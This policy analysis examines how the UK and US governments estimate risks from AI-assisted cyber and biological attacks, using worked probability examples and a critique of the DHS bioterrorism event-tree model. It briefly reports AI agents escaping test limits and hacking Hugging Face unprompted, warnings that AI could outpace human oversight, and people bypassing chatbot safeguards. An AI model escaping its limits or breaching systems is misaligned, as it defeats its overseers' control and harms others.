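The government does publish a figure for climate change, another chronic risk. Its 2026 guide cites an Environment Agency estimate that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding and that climate change could raise the number to 8 million by 2050, an increase of about 27%. This measures exposure, not the likelihood of a flood, but it gives some idea of how much a chronic risk worsens an acute one. The guide has no similar figure for AI's effect on cyber attacks. The comparison is a little unfair, since flood modellers have long records and no adversary who might learn from their results. Even so, a rough range for a broad class of attacks would probably reveal little to an attacker.

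AI's contribution is also harder to define than it sounds, because chronic risks interact. Suppose, for illustration, that a biological attack starts with a 0.1% chance of success over two years. Changes in terrorism then double the number of attempts, and AI triples the chance that each attempt succeeds. The new probability is

0.1% × 2 × 3 = 0.6%.

AI alone would have raised the probability by 0.2 percentage points, to 0.3%. But removing AI from the final situation would lower the probability by 0.4 points, from 0.6% to 0.2%. The guide doesn't define AI's contribution, so risk owners could defend either figure, and their answers are comparable only if they all use the same definition.

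The analysis will also go out of date. The government calls it a snapshot and plans to publish another before the current Parliament ends, which could be as late as 2029. The guide to the 2026 register refers risk owners to the chronic risks set out in the analysis. The analysis's description of AI was already a year old by then, though owners may well have had newer intelligence.

### The department's AI risk register

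The government also has a separate register for AI risks, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Jarvis's answer to Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, in February 2026. Jarvis said it covers the full range of AI risks to the UK, across national security, defence, the economy and society. It includes the loss-of-control scenarios Mohamed had asked about. That scope presumably includes misuse too, although Jarvis did not mention it.

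Jarvis did not list the register's entries, give a scale or update schedule, or say whether the department scores the risks at all. There appears to be no public version of the register. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the department, did not mention it in two further answers on 5 March. When an MP asked how adequate current risk modelling for frontier AI was, Narayan replied that the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, had the job of making risk evaluation more rigorous and reliable, but did not say whether current modelling was adequate. Asked about the risks of advanced AI across government, Narayan said the institute works on cyber misuse, chemical or biological risks and autonomous capabilities, but gave no figures for any of them.

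It is no longer clear who keeps the register. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter from Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, is addressed to Narayan at the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Whoever keeps the register, officials can compare its entries with those in the NSRA only if both use the same scales.

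### Preparing for AI incidents

In July 2026, a week before the new National Risk Register came out, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reported on five scenarios from the Government Office for Science. The office offered them as a structured way to explore plausible futures and make policy more robust. To stress-test a policy, officials check whether it would still work in each scenario, and they don't need to know which scenario is most likely. Having five scenarios therefore doesn't mean that each has a 20% chance of happening.

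On 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, cause serious harm. The government would also consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could help identify and report near misses (incidents that almost caused serious harm). The government also extended a programme that uses AI to strengthen its own defences. Two pilots had already found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments.

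In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) argued that laws achieve little when the state cannot enforce them, citing the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833 with four inspectors. Onwurah had already asked what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed mandatory incident reporting as one of several gaps.

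Near-miss reports could supply data for likelihood scores, which is scarce for attacks. Suppose that essential services reported n narrowly foiled AI-assisted attacks a year, and that a fraction q of such attacks would reach the scale of the register's scenario. If attacks are independent and their rate is steady, the chance of at least one on that scale in two years is

1 − e^(−2nq).

With 40 near misses a year and q at one in 1,000, the chance is about 7.7%, which would score 4 for likelihood. With q at one in 5,000, it is about 1.6%, which would score 3. Officials would learn n from reporting but would have to estimate q, so expert judgement would still matter a great deal.

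The first public indication of a trend came on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham also said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The increase in reports is large enough to take seriously, but Burnham gave no totals or measure of severity, and some of it may come from victims who have started to look for signs of AI.

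Burnham also read from a letter the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent the day before. The institute believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The passages Burnham quoted included no probability for this. Burnham proposed four principles for international discussion, one of which was that developers should report incidents rapidly.

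### The argument over a separate entry

In August 2023, the Labour MP Darren Jones complained that the new edition of the National Risk Register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers didn't know what to do about it. In July 2026 Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented the new edition to Parliament and said in the Cabinet Office announcement that AI gave criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks. The register still had no scored entry for AI. However, the government now has an AI Taskforce that reports directly to the Prime Minister, which is at least similar to the National Security Council sub-committee that Jones asked for in 2023 to track the risk.

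In its response to the 2023 edition, CLTR argued that the register should include AI among the acute risks because it could worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation. It also argued that the register should name a department or team accountable for each risk, especially risks that cut across departments. When AI is only a factor in other entries, nobody is accountable for its overall effect because each risk owner considers only part of it. In September 2025, CLTR published a report on Britain's preparedness for AI security incidents. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the report's warning that the risk of major incidents, including misuse and disruption to critical infrastructure, grows as AI becomes more powerful and more widely used.

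The case for treating AI as a factor is that separate entries for AI-assisted attacks would risk double counting and become less informative as AI use spreads. If most hackers use AI, the entries for AI-assisted cyber attacks and for cyber attacks describe nearly the same events, and the difference between their scores depends mainly on how often investigators can detect AI. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, points out that experts also disagree about what the risks from AI are and how likely they are. This disagreement makes the factor approach equally difficult, because a risk owner who adjusts the score for cyber attacks to allow for AI has to make the same uncertain judgement, which readers can't see.

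For misuse, treating AI as a factor seems better, if the government publishes the likelihood with and without AI. The case for a separate entry is stronger for agents that act outside their instructions. British planners rely on the same stockpiles and response teams for many emergencies, but in October the Cabinet Office said that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that responding would require new expertise and capabilities. If that is right, planners need a separate scenario for it. They would also have to choose an assessment period. If an agent broke into a water company's systems without anyone intending it, the break-in would presumably count as a non-malicious risk, which officials assess over five years. The same break-in would fall under the two-year period if a criminal had used the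 agent to carry it out.

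## Cyber and intelligence assessments in the UK and the United States

Cyber and intelligence agencies write about AI-enabled misuse more directly than the officials behind the National Risk Register do, but they give their judgements in words. The fullest British example is *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025 by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that helps defend the country's computer networks. Its analysts combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. The forecast covers break-ins to computer systems but not other uses of AI, such as influence operations.

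### The NCSC's judgements as percentages

The NCSC uses the government's probability yardstick, so each of its phrases has a percentage range. These are its main judgements about the period to 2027:

| Judgement | Phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of an intrusion more effective, so cyber threats become more frequent and intense | almost certainly | 95–100% |
| The time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation, already down to days, shrinks further | almost certainly | 95–100% |
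| A divide opens between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not | almost certainly | 95–100% |
| More state and non-state actors gain access to AI-enabled intrusion tools | highly likely | 80–90% |
| AI increases the volume and impact of intrusions, mainly by improving existing methods | highly likely | 80–90% |
| Criminal use of AI increases | highly likely | 80–90% |
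| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks appear | unlikely | 25–35% |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | remote chance | 0–5% |

The highest percentages are for claims about the direction of a trend. In the first row, the NCSC gave at least a 95% chance that AI would make cyber threats more frequent and intense. Either a 2% rise or a tenfold rise would make that true. The NCSC gives no probability for an attack of any particular size. Attacks are always at least as likely to increase as they are to double, which is one reason vague forecasts can have such high percentages.

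The NCSC's judgement on critical systems is conditional on defences lagging or staying the same. Suppose there is a 60% chance of that, and that critical systems would still have a 10% chance of becoming more vulnerable if defences improved. The overall probability is then between 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28% and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%, which is "unlikely" on the yardstick rather than a "realistic possibility".

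The NCSC expected that advanced attacks would still need skilled people. In 2026, TechInformed covered a report which found that AI still could not reliably run end-to-end attacks without humans. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. This may contradict the NCSC's judgement, depending on what "advanced" means, which the NCSC did not define. Even if it does, the forecast was not necessarily bad, since about three in ten events that analysts call "unlikely" should happen. The NCSC also warned that technical surprise was "likely", which on the yardstick means a 55–75% chance.

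### From a judgement to a risk figure

The judgement that AI will "highly likely" increase the volume and impact of intrusions sounds close to a measure of risk, but several quantities are missing. In a simple model, the expected yearly loss from cyber attacks is

R = λsL,

where λ is the number of attempted attacks per year, s is the share that succeed and L is the average loss from a successful attack. If AI multiplies these by a, b and c, the new expected loss is abcR. The NCSC's judgement then amounts to an 80–90% chance that ab and c are both greater than 1. It doesn't give the starting values or say how much greater.

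The judgement is consistent with both a small and a very large increase in losses. In an invented example, attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success costs £500,000, so the expected loss is £50 million a year. If AI raises the number of successful attacks by 10% and the average loss per success by 5%, the expected loss rises to about £58 million. If AI instead triples the attempts, doubles the success rate and raises the average loss per success by half, the expected loss rises to £450 million.

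The 80–90% probability is useful only alongside an estimate of how large the increase will be. If there is an 85% chance of the mild outcome and a 15% chance of no change, the expected loss is about £57 million. If the severe outcome replaces the mild one, the expected loss is £390 million. Comparing the forecast with the register would also require the share of successful attacks that reach the scale of the reasonable worst-case scenario. That share is hard to estimate from average losses, because a few very large attacks may cause most of the damage.

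The missing numbers matter little to many of the NCSC's readers. A company that learns that attackers will exploit known flaws sooner has good reason to install security fixes sooner, whatever the national total. But a minister deciding whether to spend money on cyber defence or flood defence would need those numbers.

### How the 2023 forecasts fared

The UK government made a similar set of forecasts in 2023 in *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which covers AI that can create text, images and other content. The forecast period is now over. The document describes it as "to 2025" in some places and as the next 18 months in another, which would end in the spring of 2025. An event in the autumn of 2025 would therefore count only under the first definition.

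| Judgement for the period to 2025 | Phrase and range | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developers release larger and better language models | almost certainly, 95–100% | They did |
| The pace of development slows | unlikely, 25–35% | It did not |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | highly unlikely, 10–20% | They did not, though they came closer |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking | unlikely, 25–35% | No public evidence that it did |
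| Less sophisticated attackers carry out attacks that were once beyond them | almost certainly, 95–100% | Probably, but it depends on what they could do before |
| Criminals' use of AI makes scams, fraud and ransomware more frequent and sophisticated | highly likely, 80–90% | Probably, but the government gave no baseline |
| Dependence on physical supply chains still hinders sophisticated physical attacks that use AI | almost certainly, 95–100% | Plausible, but hard to test |
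| AI speeds up some related technologies, such as biotechnology | realistic possibility, 40–50% | Probably, since almost any example would do |

Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The first four judgements are clear enough to grade. Using the middle of each range, the government's score is

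(0.025² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.30²) / 4 ≈ 0.05.

This score is good, but the questions were easy, since anyone who guessed that recent trends would continue would also have done well. Four outcomes are far too few to show whether events rated "unlikely" happen about three times in ten.

The public case from 2025 most relevant to automated hacking appears in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that hackers had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort data from governments, health care and emergency services, and religious institutions. People were still running the operation, so it was not fully automated. It is better evidence for the judgement about less sophisticated attackers, although Gabbard did not say how skilled these hackers were.

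The government's description of vulnerability discovery became outdated fastest. In 2023 it called experiments in using AI to find software flaws "significantly less mature" than other uses of AI in cyber attacks. By May 2025 the NCSC thought it highly likely that the most significant AI cyber development would come from finding and exploiting flaws. The 2023 statement described the technology at the time, but a reader who relied on it two years later would have underestimated the threat from AI-enabled vulnerability discovery.

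Several other statements can't be graded. The government wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, and that criminals would be "less likely" to create novel malware with AI, without saying what it was comparing this to. It also said that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge, which would be hard to disprove.

The government's assessment of weapons is just as hard to check, because it gave no probability for an attack. The government said generative AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological attacks. It said attackers would still need components, equipment and practical skill, but that these barriers had been falling and AI could speed up the trend. It also defined a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent", a broader definition than the one in the US Department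 of Homeland Security's formula.

### The US Annual Threat Assessment

Congress requires American intelligence agencies to publish an assessment of worldwide threats every year. The latest is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It focuses mainly on the year ahead and uses information available on 14 March 2026. The top concerns it lists for the American homeland are organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, major power competition, and weapons of mass destruction. The list does not include AI or cyber attacks.

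AI comes first in a later chapter on technological challenges, where the ODNI calls it a defining technology of the century. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted this prominence and the lack of anything on disinformation. But the AI section takes up only about one of the document's more than 30 pages, and much of it covers competition with China and the supply of advanced chips. The ODNI says little there about misuse except that AI has "the potential to aid in weapons and systems design" and influence cyber operations, and the term "potential" has no percentage range.

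The cyber section does not mention AI. Its strongest judgement is that hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with ransomware groups, will almost certainly continue their activities, which means a 95–99% chance on the American probability scale. The judgement does not address whether attacks will become more common or more damaging. The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's overall cyber threat analysis but criticised it for hedging on specific operations already under way.

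The section on weapons of mass destruction does not mention AI either. Its closest reference is to advances in biotechnology, including bioinformatics and synthetic biology, which "could lead to novel biological threats" or accidental releases. The ODNI also judges that China, North Korea and Russia "probably" have the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. "Probably" here means a 55–80% chance that the capability exists. The ODNI does not estimate the chance that one of these states would use it in the coming year, which may be far lower.

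Gabbard went slightly further than the written cyber section when she presented the assessment on 18 March, saying that AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats. Taken literally, "likely" means a 55–80% chance, well below the NCSC's 95–100% for a similar-sounding claim. The two agencies may not disagree, because the NCSC was writing about whether AI would make the threat to Britain more frequent and intense up to 2027, while Gabbard was talking about whether it would accelerate threats to the United States, probably over a shorter period. She may also have used "likely" less strictly in a speech than analysts would in a report.

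The ODNI does publish numbers for threats it can count. It estimates that Islamic State has between 12,000 and 18,000 members, and it expects the number of missiles that can threaten the American homeland to rise from over 3,000 to over 16,000 by 2035. It also estimates that North Korea takes at least $1 billion a year through cryptocurrency theft and other financial crimes. This last figure measures actual losses from hacking, but it does not separate out the share that involved AI. Better figures may exist, since the ODNI offers policymakers more information in a classified setting.

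The order of topics in the assessment is also a poor guide to what will worry Congress later in the year. *Cyber concerns and outages hijack worldwide threats hearing in Washington* (Giaritelli and Deese, 2026) reported that concerns about cyber attacks and outages dominated a House hearing on worldwide threats in November 2026. Microsoft services, bank services and a federal communications network had all failed in the days before.

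### The Homeland Threat Assessment

The Department of Homeland Security has prepared its own assessment since 2020, with more emphasis on borders, domestic terrorism and infrastructure. The 2025 edition, released on 2 October 2024, treats AI as something that makes other threats worse, not as a main threat category. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the department expected hackers to use generative AI to "incrementally enhance" their malware, vulnerability scanning and deception of victims. The word "incrementally" gives some idea of the size of the improvement, which most of the NCSC's judgements do not, but the department gave no percentage.

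In the same edition, the department warned that terrorists would use AI in their operations, messaging and recruitment, and that people had got around the safeguards meant to stop chatbots from giving out bomb-making instructions. It thought domestic extremists and criminals were the most likely to use CBRN weapons, according to Security Management's *U.S. Homeland Security Said Threat of Domestic and Foreign Terrorism Remains High*. This ranks the possible attackers but doesn't indicate how likely an attack is. These groups could account for most of the chance of an attack even if that chance were only 0.1%. Neither news report mentions any estimate of how much AI adds to it.

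A draft of the 2026 edition leaked to the journalist Ken Klippenstein before the department had released it. According to Klippenstein's *Leaked Doc*, the draft puts domestic terrorism first and expresses particular concern about mass-casualty attacks in a year that included the World Cup and the country's 250th anniversary. His account lists cyber threats among many lesser items and does not mention AI. This is weak evidence about the draft itself, because he was writing about its treatment of domestic extremists.

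### What experts can measure

Agencies can't replace phrases with figures unless somebody measures what goes into those figures. In 2026, the US National Academies asked experts which metrics could track changes in cyber risk due to AI, or show whether attackers or defenders were gaining. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports on this short consultation, which was meant to inform decisions quickly and made no formal recommendations. The experts found no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems attack or defend computers, or for tracking how those abilities change. They concluded that the abilities were advancing faster than anyone's capacity to measure them.

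Assessment is difficult partly because generative models offer no guarantees about their behaviour. A model might write a working exploit on one attempt and fail on the next, so a tester has to run the same task many times and report a success rate. The field is also moving quickly. In ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), a co-author of the consultation recalls that the hacking ability of a model called Mythos emerged while the group was still writing. Mythos's initial release was limited because of that ability.

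Tests with known answers produce numerical measures of capability. In August 2025, AI systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had to find and fix flaws that the organisers had planted in software. According to TechInformed, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (about 86%) and patched 43 (about 68%). These results have some bearing on s, the share of attacks that succeed, although real systems have defenders and real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. They don't show how many people will attempt attacks or how much each success will cost.

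The experts did expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, because it can reduce the steps needed to find flaws, write exploits and deceive victims. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and apply fixes without breaking anything, which is harder to speed up. Over a longer period, the experts thought defenders might gain a lasting advantage, since they can see their own systems and could use AI to check and repair them continuously. Like the NCSC, they did not estimate the size of these effects.

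The National Academies compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected their computers to the internet much faster than they secured them. Security was hard to quantify, even though capability was easy to demonstrate. Major incidents later led to reporting requirements and a market for cyber insurance, and risk measurement gradually became more systematic. For AI, insurance claims could add data on losses to the counts from incident reports, provided that investigators record whether the attackers used AI. In the meantime, modellers outside government have begun to use expert estimates where data are missing, as in the nine risk models of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025).

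### Words against numbers

The main argument for verbal judgements, made by the British government, is that an exact figure would look more precise than the evidence allows. Verbal judgements could also reveal less about what an agency knows. If an agency published exact probabilities and raised one from 62% to 78% just after a hacking group acquired a new tool, the group could guess that it was being watched. A broad phrase might stay the same despite that increase.

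Both are good arguments against exact figures, but much weaker ones against ranges. The NCSC publishes the yardstick along with its judgements, so anyone can look up "highly likely" and find that it means 80–90%. Printing that range beside the phrase would reveal no more secrets and imply no more precision than the phrase alone.

Readers who do not look the phrases up interpret them in very different ways. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, gave the best-known example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Kent later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

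Experiments have found the same problem among ordinary readers. Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, gave sentences from climate change reports to people in 24 countries. Most took the probability phrases in them to mean values closer to 50% than the scientists had intended. If people read intelligence reports in the same way, "almost certainly" will sound weaker than it should and "remote chance" will sound stronger. Adding numerical ranges brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

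Wintle, Fraser, Wills and colleagues (2019) tested the American intelligence yardstick in *Verbal Probabilities*, an online experiment with 924 participants. One group saw the percentage range in brackets after each phrase, another could click through to a table, a third could hover over the phrase to see the range, and a fourth got no help. With ranges in brackets, people's interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% for those without help. The other two formats made little difference. This suggests that the NCSC's practice of printing the yardstick once, near the start, may not help much. The ODNI's 2026 assessment does not include a yardstick.

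There is also evidence that broad phrases discard information that forecasters have. Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded more than 888,000 numerical forecasts of world events to the categories that intelligence analysts use, which made them consistently less accurate. But the forecasts came from a tournament whose questions had clear outcomes, so forecasters could find out how well they had done. Nobody gets that kind of practice on catastrophic AI-assisted attacks, and an analyst's choice between 1% and 3% for such an event may well be noise.

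If agencies printed ranges in brackets, a headline writer could easily turn a judgement that AI will "almost certainly (95–100%)" make cyber threats more frequent into a 95% chance of a major attack. Agencies could make this mistake less likely by including a size and a date in the judgement. "Successful ransomware attacks on British hospitals will at least double by the end of 2027" would probably need a much weaker phrase than "almost certainly", but readers would know what the percentage referred to and could check afterwards whether the increase happened.

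## The US government's numerical model of bioterrorism

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has calculated the risk of biological attacks, whereas the intelligence agencies give their judgements in words. Its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA), first issued in 2006, is a computer model that estimates the probability and death toll of a very large number of possible attacks. The BTRA is the clearest public example of what a government has to estimate to put a number on the deliberate misuse of a technology. DHS and outside reviewers disagreed sharply over whether anyone should rely on its results.

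### The assessments and who ordered them

President George W. Bush ordered the work in a biodefence directive in April 2004. The directive called for an assessment of biological threats every two years to guide spending on research and preparedness, according to the *Summary* of the National Research Council's 2008 review, *A Call for Change*. A second directive, in 2007, called for an integrated assessment of all CBRN threats. In a June 2008 presentation, DHS described this as the first end-to-end quantitative assessment of its kind.

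Much of the public history comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011) lists the early editions, and *Biodefense* (2017) adds later editions covering biological attacks.

| Assessment | Editions |
|---|---|
| Biological | 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2017, with limited reports in 2012 |
| Chemical | 2008 and 2010 |
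| Radiological and nuclear | first edition planned for 2011 |
| Integrated CBRN | 2008 and 2011 |

DHS classified all seven of the reports it had issued by 2011. It updated them every two years at first and then planned to do so every four. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), by five members of the review committee, notes that DHS declassified parts of the 2006 report for the review, so outsiders know how that year's model worked. The 2006 edition covered 28 biological agents and ranked them by expected deaths. The 2017 edition covered 37 agents and also estimated illnesses and economic costs, but only for attacks by non-state groups.

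DHS also produces "material threat assessments", which are closer to the British reasonable worst-case scenario. Each describes a plausible attack with severe consequences and estimates how many people it would expose, but gives no probability of the attack happening. For this reason, the US health department told GAO that they were not risk assessments. The department still uses them to work out what medicines and vaccines the country needs.

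### How the event tree works

The BTRA is built on an event tree, which divides an attack into steps and gives a probability for each possible outcome of each step. DHS took the approach from studies of nuclear reactor safety, according to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. The model calculates the probability of each complete path through the tree, from the decision to attack to the final outcome, by multiplying the probabilities along it, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. It then multiplies each path's probability by the average number of deaths at the end of that path. The sum over all paths is the expected loss, which is the model's measure of risk.

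In an invented example with three steps, a group that has decided to attack first chooses between two unspecified options, A and B. The attempt then either works technically or fails, and the authorities either stop it or do not. Only two paths cause deaths, one for each option, because the attempt must both work and not be stopped.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| The group chooses this option | 70% | 30% |
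| The attempt works technically | 10% | 20% |
| The authorities fail to stop it | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of the whole path | 3.5% | 3% |
| Deaths if the attack succeeds | 1,000 | 200 |
| Expected deaths per attempt | 35 | 6 |

The total is 41 expected deaths per attempt. If there is a 2% chance of an attempt in a given year, that comes to 0.82 expected deaths a year. If the chance of technical success with option A rises from 10% to 30%, expected deaths from A triple to 105 and those from B stay at 6, so the total per attempt rises 2.7-fold to 111.

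The real tree had 17 stages. Most represented decisions by the terrorists, and five represented opportunities for the authorities to detect or stop the attack. DHS evaluated each biological agent separately. An agent's tree could in theory have about 350 million paths, but many ended early, for example because the authorities had caught the attackers. In practice, the smallest tree had 1,184 paths and the largest had 192,928.

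A typical path had a probability of around one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people. At that probability, a path that would kill 20,000 people adds two millionths of an expected death to the total. The total therefore depends on many tiny contributions and on any paths that are much more likely than the rest. There have been too few biological attacks to check the probabilities against experience, so DHS asked experts to estimate them. In 2006 most of these experts worked for Battelle, the contractor that built the model.

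### An attacker who adapts

The committee's central objection was that DHS treated terrorists' decisions as random events. In the example, the group picks option A 70% of the time whatever the government does. Unlike a storm or a faulty valve, which can reasonably be modelled this way, terrorists can look at a country's defences and choose accordingly. The committee thought the analysis should produce the probability of each choice, but DHS had asked experts to supply it at the start.

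The difference matters most when a government wants to know how much a defence would help. Suppose new security measures cut the authorities' chance of failing to stop option A from 50% to 5% but have no effect on option B.

| Assumption about the group | Expected deaths before | Expected deaths after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chooses A 70% of the time | 41 | 9.5 | 77% |
| It chooses whichever option has more expected deaths | 50 | 20 | 60% |

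An adaptive group first chooses A, which has 50 expected deaths per attempt, compared with 20 for B. The new security reduces A's expected deaths to 5, so the group switches to B. The fixed-choice model still assigns 70% of attempts to A, which now rarely succeeds, so it overstates the value of the security measures.

Parnell and colleagues illustrated the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts using the BTRA's method beforehand would have given small probabilities to that target and that weapon, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This is only partly convincing, because any single path should have a small probability when there are thousands of them, and a model can still give a large total. Their stronger point is that Al-Qaeda did not choose at random among possible targets, so a method that spreads probability over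 all of them may put too little on the ones that suit the attacker best.

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* sets out three alternatives that the committee proposed. The simplest keeps the tree, but the terrorists choose the option that leads to the most expected damage at each of their decision points, instead of choosing at random. Technical success and the government's actions remain uncertain events because the terrorists can't control them.

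The second alternative also models the government's decisions. The government first chooses a set of defences d, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack a, and the government then responds with a mitigation effort m. If D is the expected damage and M is the amount that the response prevents, the government looks for the defences that achieve

min over d, max over a, min over m of [D(d, a) − M(d, a, m)].

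In the example, suppose the government can protect against only one option, protection cuts that option's chance of success to a tenth of its original value, and no later response is possible. If the government protects against A, the group chooses B and the expected toll is 20 deaths. If it protects against B, the group chooses A and the expected toll is 50. The government should therefore protect against A and expect 20 deaths per attempt, rather than the 5 it would expect if the group still chose A.

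The third alternative uses game theory and allows for random variation in the consequences of each pair of choices. The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. Red teams can find weaknesses that modellers overlooked, but they do not show how to divide a budget between defences. The committee acknowledged that each of its three models might be inadequate alone.

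### The reviewers' other criticisms

DHS reported each agent's risk as a share of the total for all agents, not as expected deaths. In the example, option A would have a relative risk of 35/41, or about 85%, and option B about 15%. The committee could not recover the original figures because DHS had not given it the total. It pointed out that the shares would not change if better detection and response cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds. The shares could help an official decide which agent to study first, but not whether biological defence deserved more money than flood defence.

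The committee also thought DHS had made the calculation needlessly complicated. Experts gave a range of uncertainty for each probability, and the computer drew 500 sets of values from those ranges. The committee showed that only the averages affect the expected result. If a step is equally likely to have a 10% or a 30% chance of success, the calculation can use 20%.

This shortcut needs care in a chain of steps. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and have a 30% chance at each of two steps, while the other half have a 10% chance at each. Multiplying the averages gives 20% × 20% = 4%, but the true chance of passing both steps is the average of 9% and 1%, which is 5%. A group that has passed the first step is more likely to be skilled, so its chance at the second is 25%. The committee's simplification works if experts allow for this when they give the second probability. The committee noted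 elsewhere that accounting for every earlier step is a daunting task for any expert.

One of the mathematical errors it reported concerned repeated attacks. Suppose that terrorists have carried out one attack and that each further attempt succeeds with probability λ until the authorities stop them. The expected number of successful attacks is then

1 / (1 − λ).

DHS had used 1 + λ/(1 + λ)² instead. When λ is 0.9, the correct answer is 10 attacks, but the DHS formula gives about 1.25. The committee advised DHS to drop repeated attacks from the model because a first attack would change the country's defences so much that the old probabilities would no longer apply.

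The committee also criticised the model because it was slow, needed its creators to run it, and was hard to update with newly recognised threats. It thought the epidemic modelling was more detailed than the medical data could support. It concluded unanimously that DHS needed a better assessment, and that nobody should base decisions on this one until the department had corrected the faults.

### The department's reply

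DHS (2008) responded at length to a draft of the review. It accepted many of the suggestions but rejected the advice to stop using the model. DHS found that advice hard to reconcile with the committee's interim report, which had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee explained that it had since seen the full 2006 assessment, and DHS replied that leading members had received a copy months before the interim report came out.

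DHS answered the main objection by saying that the experts had already considered terrorists' aims and intelligence when they estimated the probabilities. This is a fair defence of the model's estimates of existing threats. If an analyst knows that a group prefers option A and estimates a 70% chance that it will choose A, the estimate already reflects the group's reasoning. The defence is weaker when officials use the model to test a new security measure, because the 70% describes what the group would do without that measure. The analysts would have to estimate the choice again for every measure under consideration.

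DHS also argued that the committee's alternatives assumed an attacker who always knew which choices would cause the most harm. The government could not always predict this, even after a decade of sophisticated modelling. Terrorists choose based on the harm they expect to cause, and DHS had no data on their expectations. In the example, a group that has not noticed the new security might continue with option A and cause 5 expected deaths per attempt, while a well-informed group would switch to B and cause 20. The committee's approach gives the more cautious figure of 20, which is useful for planning but may be a poor estimate of what will happen.

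To support its case, DHS asked two risk analysts, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to review the literature and poll other specialists. According to DHS, the results suggested that expert probabilities and event trees were at best a reasonable way to study terrorism and at worst a matter of scientific debate. DHS had also run a simpler analysis alongside the event tree, and its results matched 75% to 80% of the ranking. This agreement is encouraging, but two methods can agree because they share mistaken assumptions.

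In the argument over relative results, DHS said it had explained that it divided each risk by the total. That was true, but the explanation did not tell the committee what the total was. DHS added that White House officials had asked for relative risk and were satisfied with it, and that restoring the original figures would take "a push of a button". If so, the model could produce absolute figures, and leaving them out was a choice about presentation.

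DHS admitted to one mathematical mistake, but said that it had already corrected the mistake and that the results were unaffected. It also said the committee had criticised the wrong epidemic model, one that DHS was considering for 2008. The 2006 edition had used that type of model for only the six contagious agents. The final review kept the criticism. In a public statement that October, DHS (2008) promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions.

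### Later editions and how DHS used them

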